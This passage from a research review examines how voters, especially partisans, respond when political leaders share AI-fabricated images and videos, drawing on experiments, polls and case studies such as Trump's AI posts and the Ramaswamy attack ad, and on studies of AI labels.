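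### Reasons or rationalisations?

All of these accounts assume that people's reasons make them more tolerant of the fabrication. The rival explanation is that people support the leader first and then look for a reason to excuse him. On that view, the Biden voter thought of the appeal to patriotism afterwards, and a different excuse would have worked just as well.

*Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (2024) argues that people choose to imagine alternatives to reality that justify the moral judgments they already prefer. Moral beliefs themselves may also follow political support. PsyPost's *New study indicates Republicans revised their moral beliefs* describes research from the 2016 election in which Republicans' moral beliefs moved closer to Trump's. The researchers, Kidd and Vitriol, could not tell whether this reflected something about Republicans or something about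 Trump. The surveys by Kim and colleagues don't settle whether moral beliefs follow political support, because participants already knew which politician had made the statement when they chose a standard for judging it.

Other results are harder to explain as rationalisation. Galak and Critcher's participants did not excuse their own politician's lies about his past, and Hahl and colleagues found that group membership alone did not make a liar seem authentic. But people who rationalise need an excuse that sounds respectable, and one is easier to find for a lie about immigration than for an invented childhood. These results therefore show that people don't excuse everything from a politician they support, but not that their stated reasons are their real ones.

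Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by refuting the reason supporters give. Suppose supporters say they excuse an AI image of a crime because it illustrates a real crime wave, and researchers then convince half of them that crime has fallen. If that belief was why they excused the image, those supporters should become less tolerant of it, but if they were rationalising, they should keep excusing it and give a new reason, perhaps that it was only a joke.

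Researchers could also ask about the rule before naming the politician. For example, they could ask people whether a government office may post an altered photograph of someone it has arrested, then show the same people a real case from one party or the other a few weeks later. People who rationalise would relax the rule for their own side and tighten it for the other, while those with a consistent standard would give the same answer both times. The study would also need a check for expressive responding.

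If people excuse a fabricated image because of the grievance it is meant to illustrate, critics can reduce tolerance for it by disputing that grievance. But if the grievance is only a rationalisation, winning that argument will change little while people still support the leader.

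## Do leaders lose support for sharing fabrications?

A supporter can think that a leader was wrong to post a fake image and still vote for him. Disapproval and loss of support therefore need separate measures, but polls usually report only disapproval. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, measured both in three studies of Americans between April and June 2024. Participants read descriptions of AI-fabricated videos made by a party's candidates but did not see any videos, and the descriptions named no leader.

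### Which uses of AI people object to

The first study surveyed 1,199 people from a panel run by the polling company Ipsos, with quotas to match the US electorate. They read short descriptions of ways that campaigns use AI, drawn at random from a list of 15, and rated their agreement with the statement "This AI use is not how political campaigns should act" for each one. Jungherr and colleagues treated agreement as a sign that people saw a norm violation, meaning conduct that breaks the accepted rules of politics. For eight of the uses, the table gives the share who agreed and the share who said the use worried them.

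| Use of AI | Norm violation | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social media posts from invented supporters | 70% | 76% |
| Deepfakes that flatter the candidate | 69% | 72% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | 68% | 72% |
| Robocalls that impersonate the candidate or a volunteer | 64% | 69% |
| Funny or fantastical pictures of the candidate | 57% | 56% |
| Drafting emails, speeches and policy documents | 55% | 63% |
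| Transcribing meetings and speeches | 53% | 54% |
| Planning routes for door-to-door canvassers | 48% | 50% |

More than half of the responses objected even to AI transcription, so the deception in deepfakes added only about 15 points to a widespread dislike of AI in campaigns. People objected to flattering deepfakes as often as to hostile ones. They objected less to obvious fantasy, such as the picture of Trump as pope, although the description of such pictures also said they could help candidates connect with voters.

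### Do parties pay for deception?

The third study tested whether a party loses support when people learn that its candidates use deepfakes. Its 4,451 participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and were split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some, chosen at random, read a report that Democratic candidates were using AI to make videos showing their opponents in fictional scenarios, such as making controversial statements. Others read the same report about Republicans, and a control group read nothing.

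The appendices to an earlier version, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), contain the full estimates. The changes in the table below are differences from the control group on scales from 1 to 7. The last column shows how the control group rated the party.

| Respondents | Party accused | Change in norm violation | Change in opinion of that party | Control group's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
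| Democrats | Democratic | +0.56 | −0.12 | 5.34 |
| Democrats | Republican | +0.84 | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Republicans | Republican | +0.23 | +0.14 | 5.33 |
| Republicans | Democratic | +0.54 | −0.02 | 2.52 |
| Independents | Democratic | +0.50 | −0.09 | 3.39 |
| Independents | Republican | +0.62 | +0.11 | 2.71 |

Every change in the norm violation column is statistically significant, but none of the changes in opinion of the accused party is. Inattention doesn't explain the lack of significant change in opinion, because in every group at least 85% of participants could say afterwards what the report had described, and at least 91% could name the party.

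Jungherr and colleagues conclude that partisans disapprove of deceptive AI in principle but won't penalise their own party for it. The second claim has better support. The norm violation question was about whether campaigns should use AI at all, and it named no party. A Republican could read about Republican deepfakes, become more hostile to AI in politics, and still not think his own party had behaved unusually badly. The Republicans' increase of 0.23 was also barely significant, and the report about their own party did not make them more worried about AI in campaigns.

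In the only significant change, Republicans who read about Republican deception rated the Democrats 0.19 points lower than the control group did. They may have responded to criticism of their own party by thinking worse of their opponents. But the study compared 12 such ratings, and if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time.

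### How large a loss could the experiment have missed?

A non-significant result might mean that there was no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish these, Jungherr and colleagues ran equivalence tests. They chose in advance the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, 0.216 standard deviations in either direction. For each rating, they then tested separately whether the data ruled out a fall at least that large and a rise at least that large. If the data rule out both, any real effect must be smaller than the threshold.

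All the non-significant changes in party ratings passed the test. The threshold was between 0.26 and 0.34 points on the 7-point scale, depending on how much each group's ratings varied. The experiment therefore rules out a large average penalty, but a smaller one could still matter in an election. If one Democrat in 20 lowered their rating of the party by four points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. A drop of that size is within the 95% confidence interval for Democrats' ratings of their own party (−0.28 to +0.05), and a party that lost one supporter in 20 could lose a close race. A similar loss among Republicans is unlikely, since the interval for their own party runs from −0.03 to +0.31.

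The study's design probably made a penalty harder to find. Participants rated a whole party after reading about a few unnamed candidates, and someone can turn against a candidate without thinking less of the party. They also read a paragraph once, whereas a fake outside the study can provoke days of news coverage and arguments. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the effect. The paragraph also partly praised the videos, calling them "captivating" and mentioning their success with audiences that parties struggle to reach. In five of the six comparisons, people who read it became significantly more inclined to think that AI could make politics interesting and engage voters.

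The design may have overstated the penalty because nobody defended the videos. A real leader and his allies usually offer supporters an excuse, such as calling the post a joke.

### Anger at AI instead of the party

The second study, with 1,985 people, found that reports of deception changed opinions of AI more than opinions of politicians. It compared a control group with people who read about AI used for deception, routine campaign work or voter targeting. The reports had no effect on party ratings, but they said that candidates from all parties did these things, which gave readers no reason to prefer one party to another. The result is therefore weak evidence that deception carries no penalty.

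The researchers also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately, at least for now. In the control group, 29% said yes, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. Jungherr and colleagues' estimates imply that about 31% of those who read about targeting and 32% of those who read about routine work said yes. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from reading about deception, though a little may come from reading about any use of AI in campaigns. The difference between the deception and routine-work groups was not quite statistically significant.

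The third study asked the same question, and only Democrats clearly changed their answers. Their support for a halt started at 28% and rose 12 points after they read about Republican deception and 7 points after they read about Democratic deception. Among independents and Republicans, who started at 34% and 39%, the changes ranged from zero to five points and were not significant.

Some readers also lost confidence in elections. Democrats who read about Republican deception rated elections 0.21 points less fair than the control group did, and independents who read about Democratic deception rated them 0.23 points less fair. The other four comparisons showed no significant difference.

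These results suggest poor incentives, because a party that uses deepfakes can keep any advantage they bring while AI companies face much of the public anger. Jungherr and colleagues caution that this anger may not produce new laws, citing gun control in the United States, where strong public concern has coexisted with inaction.

### Opinions of three videos that Trump posted

People in YouGov's October 2025 poll watched videos that Trump had actually posted and said whether they approved of him posting each one. They saw the jet video, one of a fake arrest of Barack Obama, and one of an imagined Gaza with a golden statue of Trump and a Trump hotel.

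| Video | All: disapprove / approve | Democrats: disapprove | Independents: disapprove | Republicans: disapprove / approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 70% / 19% | 96% | 72% | 43% / 42% |
| Obama's arrest | 69% / 21% | 95% | 73% | 38% / 48% |
| Gaza | 66% / 20% | 93% | 71% | 35% / 45% |

Republicans split almost evenly over the jet video and leaned towards approving of the other two. They most often chose the word "funny" (43%) to describe the jet video, while respondents overall most often chose "unpresidential" (60%).

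These figures don't isolate the effect of Trump's endorsement because there was no comparison version posted by someone else. Respondents also disapproved, by 62% to 23%, of online videos made with AI tools, and by 53% to 29% they considered Trump's social media posts usually or always inappropriate. Someone who disapproved of the jet video might have objected to AI, the sewage, Trump, or any president posting such a thing.

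The missing comparison could change what the Republican result means. If 60% of another group of Republicans had disapproved of the jet video when a stranger posted it, the 43% who disapproved in the actual poll would suggest that Trump's name made Republicans more tolerant. If only 30% had disapproved, it would suggest that they hold a president to a higher standard. Many respondents chose the word "unpresidential", which is weak evidence that some people do apply a higher standard, but YouGov supplied the list of adjectives, and hardly anyone would use that word about a stranger.

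An earlier poll shows how much a question's wording matters. In August 2024, after Trump had shared fake images of the singer Taylor Swift, the research firm Savanta surveyed 2,004 American adults. One in four said they were "disappointed" in him for sharing them, including 23% of Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans less confident than Democrats in spotting AI deepfakes* (2024). Some of the others may also have minded, because people are disappointed only in someone they expected better of, and many of Trump's opponents presumably hadn't expected better of him.

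### Why disapproval may cost few votes

Much of the disapproval in the YouGov poll came from people who were unlikely to vote for Trump anyway. YouGov weighted its sample so that about 31% were Democrats and 32% Republicans, based on the party they had named around the 2024 election. With those shares, Democrats account for about 30 of the 70 percentage points of disapproval of the jet video, independents for 27, and Republicans for 14, or about one in five of the people who disapproved.

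Democratic disapproval was also so high, at 96%, that it could hardly have risen even if the video had been far worse. Similarly, in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment, Democrats in the control group already rated the Republican Party at 1.99 on a scale that stops at 1, so we can't infer much about whether opponents were angry from the lack of change in their ratings. But this cannot explain the results for a party's own supporters, who started above 5, or for independents, who started around 3. Both groups had room to lower their ratings, but on average they didn't lower them much.

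Opponents' anger could still hurt a leader if it made them more likely to vote or to donate to his rivals. Neither the poll nor the experiment measured that.

A leader can lose few votes even when most of his supporters disapprove of a fabricated post, because they weigh it against everything else they care about. In a hypothetical group of 100 supporters, preference for the leader over his opponent ranges evenly from 0 to 10 points. All of them dislike a fake video he has shared, and it lowers each person's preference by half a point. Only the five who started below half a point would switch. The 2015 experiment on Trump's false statements is consistent with this, since his supporters accepted the corrections and still planned to vote for him.

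The same reasoning suggests a penalty should be larger in a party primary. Primary candidates usually have similar policies, so more voters are nearly indifferent between them, and a voter can reject one without helping the other party. Jungherr and colleagues asked only about parties, so their results don't test this.

### An attack ad that may have cost votes

A case from October 2026 suggests that voters sometimes punish a candidate for an attack. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, ran a widely condemned ad in which the estranged birth mother of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, called Acton a liar and disputed her account of an unstable childhood. Acton says that her mother's partner sexually abused her as a child. The campaign said it had produced the ad with Acton's mother, according to PBS News' *Ramaswamy campaign says it produced ad with Amy Acton's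 mother* (2026). The ad does not appear to be fabricated, and the coverage mentions no use of AI, so the case is not evidence of how voters respond to AI-fabricated content.

YouGov's *Most registered voters disapprove of Vivek Ramaswamy’s ad attacking opponent Amy Acton* (2026) found that disapproval rose after people heard Acton's account. The account changed Republicans' views more than Democrats', possibly because more Democrats already disapproved.

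In a separate poll, Suffolk University and USA TODAY surveyed 500 likely Ohio voters between October 21 and 26, and 72% had seen or heard about the ad. Seven respondents said it had moved them from Ramaswamy to Acton, and one said it had moved them the other way, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Vivek Ramaswamy attack ad backfires as Ohioans switch votes to Acton*. The net change was six people, or 1.2% of the sample, but each switch took a vote from one candidate and gave it to the other, so the change accounted for 2.4 points of Acton's 4-point lead.

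Seven people are far too few for a reliable estimate. Some of them may already have been moving towards Acton and named the ad because it was in the news. Isenstadt (2026), in *Controversial ad backfiring on Ramaswamy, GOP poll finds*, reports that a Republican poll also found that the ad was hurting Ramaswamy. This makes the direction of the effect more credible, but not its size.

If the ad did cost Ramaswamy votes, it may have done more damage than the deepfakes in the experiment for several reasons. A named candidate attacked a named woman over a painful part of her life, and many voters saw the ad itself instead of reading a description of it. Senior Republicans also condemned it. Governor Mike DeWine and former governor John Kasich both urged Ramaswamy to withdraw the ad, so a Republican could object to it without siding with the Democrats. After the jet video, by contrast, the most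 senior Republican in the House defended Trump.

Ramaswamy's campaign had committed more than $4 million to airing the ad through Election Day. On October 29, five days before the vote, he confirmed that it was off the air and said it "ran to completion" (Stevenson, 2026, *Vivek Ramaswamy discontinues attack ad that triggered backlash*). He did not say that the criticism had changed his plans, but ending the ad early would make sense if his campaign also thought it was losing him votes.

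## How does partisanship change the response?

In YouGov's October 2025 poll, Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to disapprove of Trump posting the jet video. Three processes could produce a gap like this. Supporters may trust the leader and treat his post as evidence. They may want to protect their side, and so accept or excuse whatever helps it. Or they may already hold beliefs that make the content seem plausible, whoever posts it.

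These processes usually work together, because leaders mostly post things that suit their own side. Suppose a video appears to show a Democratic governor taking a bribe, and a Republican leader shares it. His supporters trust him, would like the governor to be guilty, and may have suspected her already. The explanations predict different reactions only when someone else shares the video. The table gives the gap in belief each would predict for this video if it were the only process at work.

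| Explanation | No sharer named | Republican leader shares it | Democratic leader shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | No gap | Republicans believe it more | Democrats believe it more |
| Protecting one's side | Republicans believe it more | Republicans believe it more, perhaps by a wider margin | Republicans believe it more |
| Prior beliefs | Republicans believe it more | Same gap as with no name | Same gap as with no name |

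The margin might widen in the middle case because a Republican who rejected the video would also have to admit that his own leader had posted a fake. In the last column, a Democratic leader has little reason to post a video that harms a fellow Democrat unless she thinks it is real, so viewers from both parties might find it more convincing.

### Evidence for each explanation

In 2015, attaching Trump's name to his statements made his supporters believe them more and Democrats believe them less, so trust in the leader must be part of the explanation. But changing the name attached to a statement cannot show whether people are protecting their side or relying on prior beliefs, since people who want a claim to be true often have reasons to expect it.

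Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by assigning people to sides at random. Their two experiments had 1,411 American participants. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes the design, a sham personality test put each person on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true or false.

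The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish true statements from false ones and how readily they answer "true". Participants accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge. Wanting a claim to be true is therefore enough to create a bias. Prior knowledge may still matter a great deal among real Democrats and Republicans, who have spent years reading different news. The study also used ordinary factual statements that no leader had endorsed, and people presumably care less about a team they joined a few minutes ago than about their party.

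Trust can change with experience. In three experiments reported in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants repeatedly received messages from sources on their own side or the other, then learned whether each source had been right. At first they relied more on their own side, especially if they were strongly hostile to the other. With feedback, this bias shrank or even reversed as they came to rely on accurate sources from either side. Paying them for accuracy did not change how they learned, which suggests they already wanted to be right.

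Participants learned less well when they were less certain how reliable a source was. Followers of a real leader usually face the same uncertainty, because they rarely get prompt feedback that both sides accept. A supporter who sees a fact-check of the White House's arrest photograph may also see an official calling the picture a meme.

The evidence on prior beliefs is less direct. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid participants in a laboratory to classify news items as true or false. Some items were AI-generated misinformation, and in one phase participants also saw an estimate of the probability that AI had written the item. Average accuracy was about the same in every phase, but participants' ideology strongly influenced which items they got wrong. Because money was at stake, these errors may reflect what participants already believed, but the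 experiment can't rule out that they were protecting their political side.

### Real photographs that people take for AI

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a preregistered experiment on political images, found that partisanship can make people reject real photographs. Its 1,800 participants judged images drawn at random from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half the pool was authentic and half was AI-generated, with a balance of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican images. The experiment did not vary who shared the images, so it did not test the effect of a leader's endorsement.

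Participants called 58.8% of the images AI-generated when only 50% were, an excess the researchers call "AI attribution bias". They correctly identified 81.8% of the AI images but only 64.1% of the authentic ones, so they rejected a real photograph about twice as often as they accepted a fake. Partisanship made this worse, because participants often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their political views.

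The result could reflect a desire to protect one's own party, prior beliefs, or both. A Democrat might reject a genuine photograph of a cheering Republican crowd because it is unwelcome, or because he sincerely doubts that so many people came. Barari and colleagues found a similar pattern in video, where people often mistook real footage of a scandal in their own party for a deepfake.

Partisanship may have less effect on how people judge fakes. *Role of Partisanship in Detection of Political Audio-visual Deepfakes* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025) surveyed 400 American voters and did not find that they were better at detecting deepfakes that clashed with their politics. This is a little surprising, because if partisans simply demand more evidence for unwelcome content, they should catch more unwelcome fakes as well as reject more unwelcome photographs. However, a sample of 400 could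 easily miss a modest effect, and visible flaws in a fake may influence viewers more than what they would like to believe.

The level of suspicion also depends on the setting. In the Utah Valley University study of videos about a housing measure, only 19% of participants guessed "deepfake". People sorting a series of partisan images from social media have much more reason to expect fakes. A leader who posts many AI images may lead people to expect fakes from his account, and his opponents might then dismiss his genuine photographs too.

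Knowing about generative AI mainly helped participants recognise synthetic images. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, was associated with better judgments of both synthetic and real images. Teaching people to spot AI artefacts may therefore do little to stop them from wrongly rejecting real photographs.

### Is hostility to the other party the cause?

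People could protect their side out of loyalty to their own party or hatred of the other. Earlier research suggested that hatred was important, because people with more negative views of the opposing party shared more false news, but this correlation doesn't show that hatred caused the sharing.

In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026) tested whether affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, affects false news sharing. A manuscript of the same study, with the same title (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024), describes how they changed participants' polarization. In May 2021, participants played two rounds of a money game with a fictional player they believed supported the other party. He gave a random half of participants $8 in each round and gave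 the rest nothing, citing their party among his reasons. Participants then rated how likely they were to share true and false political headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely).

The analysis covered 785 people who shared political news on social media. Meeting the generous opponent reduced affective polarization but not willingness to share false news, which was 0.12 points higher than among people who met the ungenerous opponent (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.28). Whether a headline suited the participant's party mattered far more. Among people who met the ungenerous opponent, willingness to share false headlines was about one point higher when the headlines suited their party than when they did not.

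One possible effect of warmer feelings was that people became 0.22 points more willing to share false headlines that suited the other party. Oddly, their willingness to share false headlines that suited their own party hardly changed. The increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran, so it may be due to chance.

These results suggest that briefly improving people's feelings toward the other side would not stop them from spreading their own side's falsehoods. They are weaker evidence about hostility in general, because the game reduced affective polarization by only about 0.15 standard deviations and the confidence interval includes a 0.05-point fall in sharing. If the effect grows in proportion, reducing polarization by a full standard deviation could lower sharing by about a third of a point. That would be a real benefit, but much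 smaller than the one-point difference between congenial and uncongenial headlines.

In a larger set of experiments with 8,385 people in total, Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) found that reducing hostility did not make participants less willing to accept undemocratic conduct (*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*). Jenke (2024), however, used the same kind of money game and estimated that lower polarization reduces belief in misinformation. Calianos and colleagues object that this estimate depends on strong modelling assumptions, and that the game itself had no detectable effect on belief in Jenke's data.

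None of these experiments involved AI media or a leader's post. If their findings apply here, hatred of the target is probably not the main reason supporters share or excuse a leader's fabrication. They may like the leader or find the message plausible.

### Do Republicans and Democrats differ?

Most AI political ads came from the Republican side, but the people who see a leader's fakes are not necessarily his supporters. In YouGov (2025), 50% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans had seen Trump's jet video before the poll. Democrats were also more likely to have seen his videos of Barack Obama's arrest (21% to 14%) and of an imagined Gaza (26% to 13%).

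Evidence that susceptibility differs between partisan groups is weak. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes people across political and educational lines who believed false news that suited their views and rejected real news that did not. Kumar and colleagues found that progressives detected deepfakes better than other ideological groups, but detection rates in the Utah study were almost the same in both parties. According to the Washington Examiner, 45% of Republicans told the research firm Savanta that they were slightly or not at all confident of recognising fake images or video, compared with 35% of Democrats. But confident participants in the Utah study were no more accurate than the rest.

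Age may matter more than party. In *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) found that older people showed more partisan bias in judging and sharing political information. MedBound Times reported that older people could still tell true from false but favoured whatever matched their party. Older adults were also worse than younger ones at telling AI pictures from photographs.

The clearest gap between the parties is in tolerance of AI-fabricated content, and it widens as the questions concern Trump more directly. The table combines survey results from Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*, YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) and the earlier YouGov poll.

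| Survey answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports protections against deepfakes that use someone's voice and likeness without permission | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Unacceptable for a president to post AI-altered content about real events | 91% | 57% | 34 points |
| Disapproves of Trump posting the jet video | 96% | 43% | 53 points |

This pattern would make sense if Republicans shared the general rule but relaxed it for their own president. But the questions also differ in other ways. The jet video is an obvious fantasy, and someone could consistently accept it and still object to doctored pictures of real events.

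Republicans' acceptance also depends on what the president does. In the 2026 poll, only 19% of them found it acceptable for a president to post AI-altered content about real events, while 66% found it acceptable to question the legitimacy of a presidential election. They may have judged altered content more harshly because it deceives people without an obvious purpose, but respondents were not asked why.

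These polls cannot show whether Republicans are more tolerant by nature or because a Republican was president. Experiments that give each party the same chance to excuse its own side have mixed results. PsyPost describes two on undemocratic actions, which the researchers randomly presented as helping, hurting or not affecting the participant's party. In one, Republicans responded more to partisan advantage. In the other, which described a president barring members of a political group from office by designating it a terrorist organisation, members of both parties responded almost identically. Opinions of a Democratic president who posted AI videos as often as Trump would be more informative, but there has been no such president.

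Partisans may also agree about the facts and differ only in how much the deception bothers them. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann ran two experiments with 1,040 people about politicians who deliberately misled the public. Sharing the politician's party had only a weak effect on whether participants called this lying.

### Independents

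If trust in a leader's endorsement comes from party loyalty, independents should respond least to the leader's name. But many independents lean towards a party, so they are not a neutral control group. Anderson and colleagues counted leaners as partisans and excluded "pure" independents, so their experiment did not measure how people with no party preference respond.

Asked whether a president may post AI-altered content about real events, 77% of independents said no, 6% said yes and 17% were unsure. Their 6% is close to the Democrats' 4% and well below the Republicans' 19%. Independents might oppose such posts on principle, but they might also just dislike Trump, whom only 28% of them viewed favourably in February 2026, according to PRRI's *New Poll* (2026).

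Jungherr and colleagues' experiment is a fairer comparison. Independents became similarly critical of AI campaigning whichever party had used deepfakes, which suggests a general rule.

### When a leader's own party objects

Criticism from the leader's own side could change the response because supporters trust the critic more than an opponent and, as with the Ohio attack ad, can object without siding with the other party. The critic is also speaking against his own interest, so he is less likely to be objecting for political gain.

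Experiments on ordinary false statements support this. Clayton and Willer found that Republicans became more confident in elections after reading Republicans' statements that the 2020 result was legitimate than after reading similar messages from other sources. *Corrections vs. Prebunking*, a preliminary draft by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, tested how long such effects last. Before the 2022 midterms, some of the 3,772 respondents read four articles about Republican judges and officials who had affirmed the 2020 result, and others read about subjects such as cooking or hiking. The political articles increased belief that Joe Biden was the rightful winner and reduced estimates of fraud, but most of these effects faded in surveys over the next three months. Because the other articles were unrelated to the election, this experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the officials'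 party.

Both experiments measured belief. They did not test whether a co-partisan's criticism makes supporters less tolerant of a fabricated post, and the best-known recent case provides only partial evidence on that.

On February 5, 2026, a video appeared on Trump's Truth Social account, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Deletes Video Showing Obamas As Apes*. Most of it promoted false claims about fraud in the 2020 election. Near the end, it showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes, a racist trope with a long history. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended it as part of an internet meme based on *The Lion King* and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage", according to WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026).

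Senator Tim Scott, the only Black Republican in the Senate, wrote that he was "praying it was fake" and called on Trump to remove it. Fox News reported that other Republicans in Congress followed, including Senator Roger Wicker, who called it "totally unacceptable". The video came down on Friday, about 12 hours after it appeared. The White House reversed its position and said a staff member had posted the video by mistake. NOTUS noted that the reversal came after Republicans began to speak out.

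That evening, Trump said he had seen only the start of the video before giving it to staff to post. He refused to apologise and said, "I didn't make a mistake" (Fatimah and Sexton, 2026, *Trump removes racist video of Obamas after backlash*). These reports do not establish whether anyone used AI to make the clip, so a leader's account shared an offensive altered video, but not clearly AI-fabricated content.

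Republican criticism probably helped get the video removed. Democrats had also condemned Trump's earlier AI videos, but Republicans in Congress had dismissed those as "jest" and "satire", according to The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts*. The White House may instead have retreated because the video was racist, regardless of who complained. But the racism was also the reason Republicans spoke out, so one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

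There is no sign that the episode changed many voters' opinions of Trump. His job approval in YouGov's polls was 39% on January 23–26, 2026, 37% on February 6–9 and 39% on February 13–16. PRRI found that 81% of Republicans viewed him favourably between February 10 and 18, down from 85% at the end of 2025, but much else happened in those weeks. His ratings among Republicans also vary without any such scandal. In January, his net approval among them in YouGov's polls went from +77 to +62 to +72 over three successive weeks.

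Approval ratings are a poor measure of tolerance for one post. A better test would show three groups of supporters the same fabricated post. One group would also see criticism from a Republican, another would see identical criticism from a Democrat, and the third would see no criticism. Some people in each group should also see the leader's defence, because supporters usually hear both the criticism and the defence.

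### Countries with more than two main parties

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where nearly every voter can sort politicians into "ours" and "theirs". In a multiparty system, a leader's own voters may be a fifth of the electorate, and many other people neither support him nor see him as their main opponent. His endorsement might affect fewer people there. Disappointed supporters could also switch to a similar rival, as they can in an American primary, so he might lose more of them. Criticism from a coalition partner might have some of the effect that criticism from a co-partisan has in America. No experiment has tested these possibilities with a leader's AI posts.

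The best comparison is the study of deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, which used AI-fabricated media from another source. The Netherlands has many parties and more trust in the press than the United States, but Petrova reported that Dutch and American viewers reacted in nearly identical ways. This suggests that a fake's effect on its target does not depend on a two-party system, but it does not show whether the effect of a leader's endorsement depends on one.

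*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that in Sudan, comments on a deepfake depended more on whether people agreed with its political message than on whether the footage was real. Many who rejected such material seemed to do so because they opposed the side it served, not because they had detected the AI. They might accept an equally fake video from their own side. But people who comment on political posts are unusually committed, so the wider Sudanese public may be less partisan.

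The bias towards one's own side probably exists in most countries, because Hubeny and colleagues produced it with imaginary teams and Ramos and Van Boven's participants came from Brazil as well as the United States. Its size is much less likely to be the same everywhere. The 53-point gap over the jet video reflects American parties and one unusually divisive president, so it can't be used to predict how German or Brazilian voters would react to a similar post from their own leaders.

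## Do labels still work when the person sharing is a political leader?

When a leader posts a fabricated picture, supporters who trust him may take the post as evidence that the picture is real, while a label gives them evidence that it is not. Researchers have tested AI labels on images from ordinary or anonymous accounts, and warning labels on a leader's written claims, but apparently not AI labels on fabricated images from a leader's account. Any answer therefore has to combine the two kinds of result.

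### What a label tells people

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the content. A harm label warns that the content may mislead. Many AI images deceive nobody, and people often mislead others without AI, for example by captioning a genuine photograph of one protest as another. That photograph deserves a harm label, but calling it AI-generated would be false. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest probably qualifies for both labels.

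*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claims. The experiments concerned AI-fabricated media in general and did not vary who posted it.

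The first experiment, with 3,223 people, compared four labels with no label. The changes in the table are in standard deviations.

| Label | Part of its wording | Belief in the claims | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Generated | "generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.14 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Artificial | "edited or digitally altered" | significant fall | significant fall |
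| Manipulated | "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | −0.27 | significant fall |
| False | "reviewed by independent fact-checkers" | −0.23 | significant fall |

In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label combining both messages, that an image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people, reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI-generated label again had no significant effect on sharing (−0.07). Across all the labels, the perceived credibility of the image fell by 0.34 and belief in the claims by 0.25, which would be consistent with some viewers coming to doubt the image but still believing the claim.

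These changes are modest. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, a fall of 0.25 standard deviations would be about 0.3 points. Some participants also said they had not noticed the label at first, even though they were looking at only one post.

A Dutch experiment found even less evidence that labels work. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,018 people an AI-made image with a false claim about climate change or immigration. The image had either no label or a warning attributed to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users (a "community note"). Every warning said that the image was AI-made and the claim misleading. With both topics combined, none of the warnings had a significant effect. But average belief in the false claim was roughly 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations lower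 in all three labelled groups, and effects of that size can easily fail to reach significance with about 250 people per group.

On the immigration images, community notes cut belief in the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56 on a 7-point scale. They worked best on participants with strong anti-immigration views, who had the most reason to want the claim to be true. This gives some hope that notes would also work on leaders' posts, since supporters have a similar reason to want their leader's claims to be true. But this is one result among many comparisons, and the notes made no significant difference on climate change.

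### Why labels did not weaken written arguments

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policy proposals, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support for the proposals by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

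About 92% of participants who saw a label believed it. An earlier version of the paper (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reported 94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one. Yet neither label significantly changed how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. The 95% confidence interval rules out the AI label reducing persuasion by more than about 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the message's effect.

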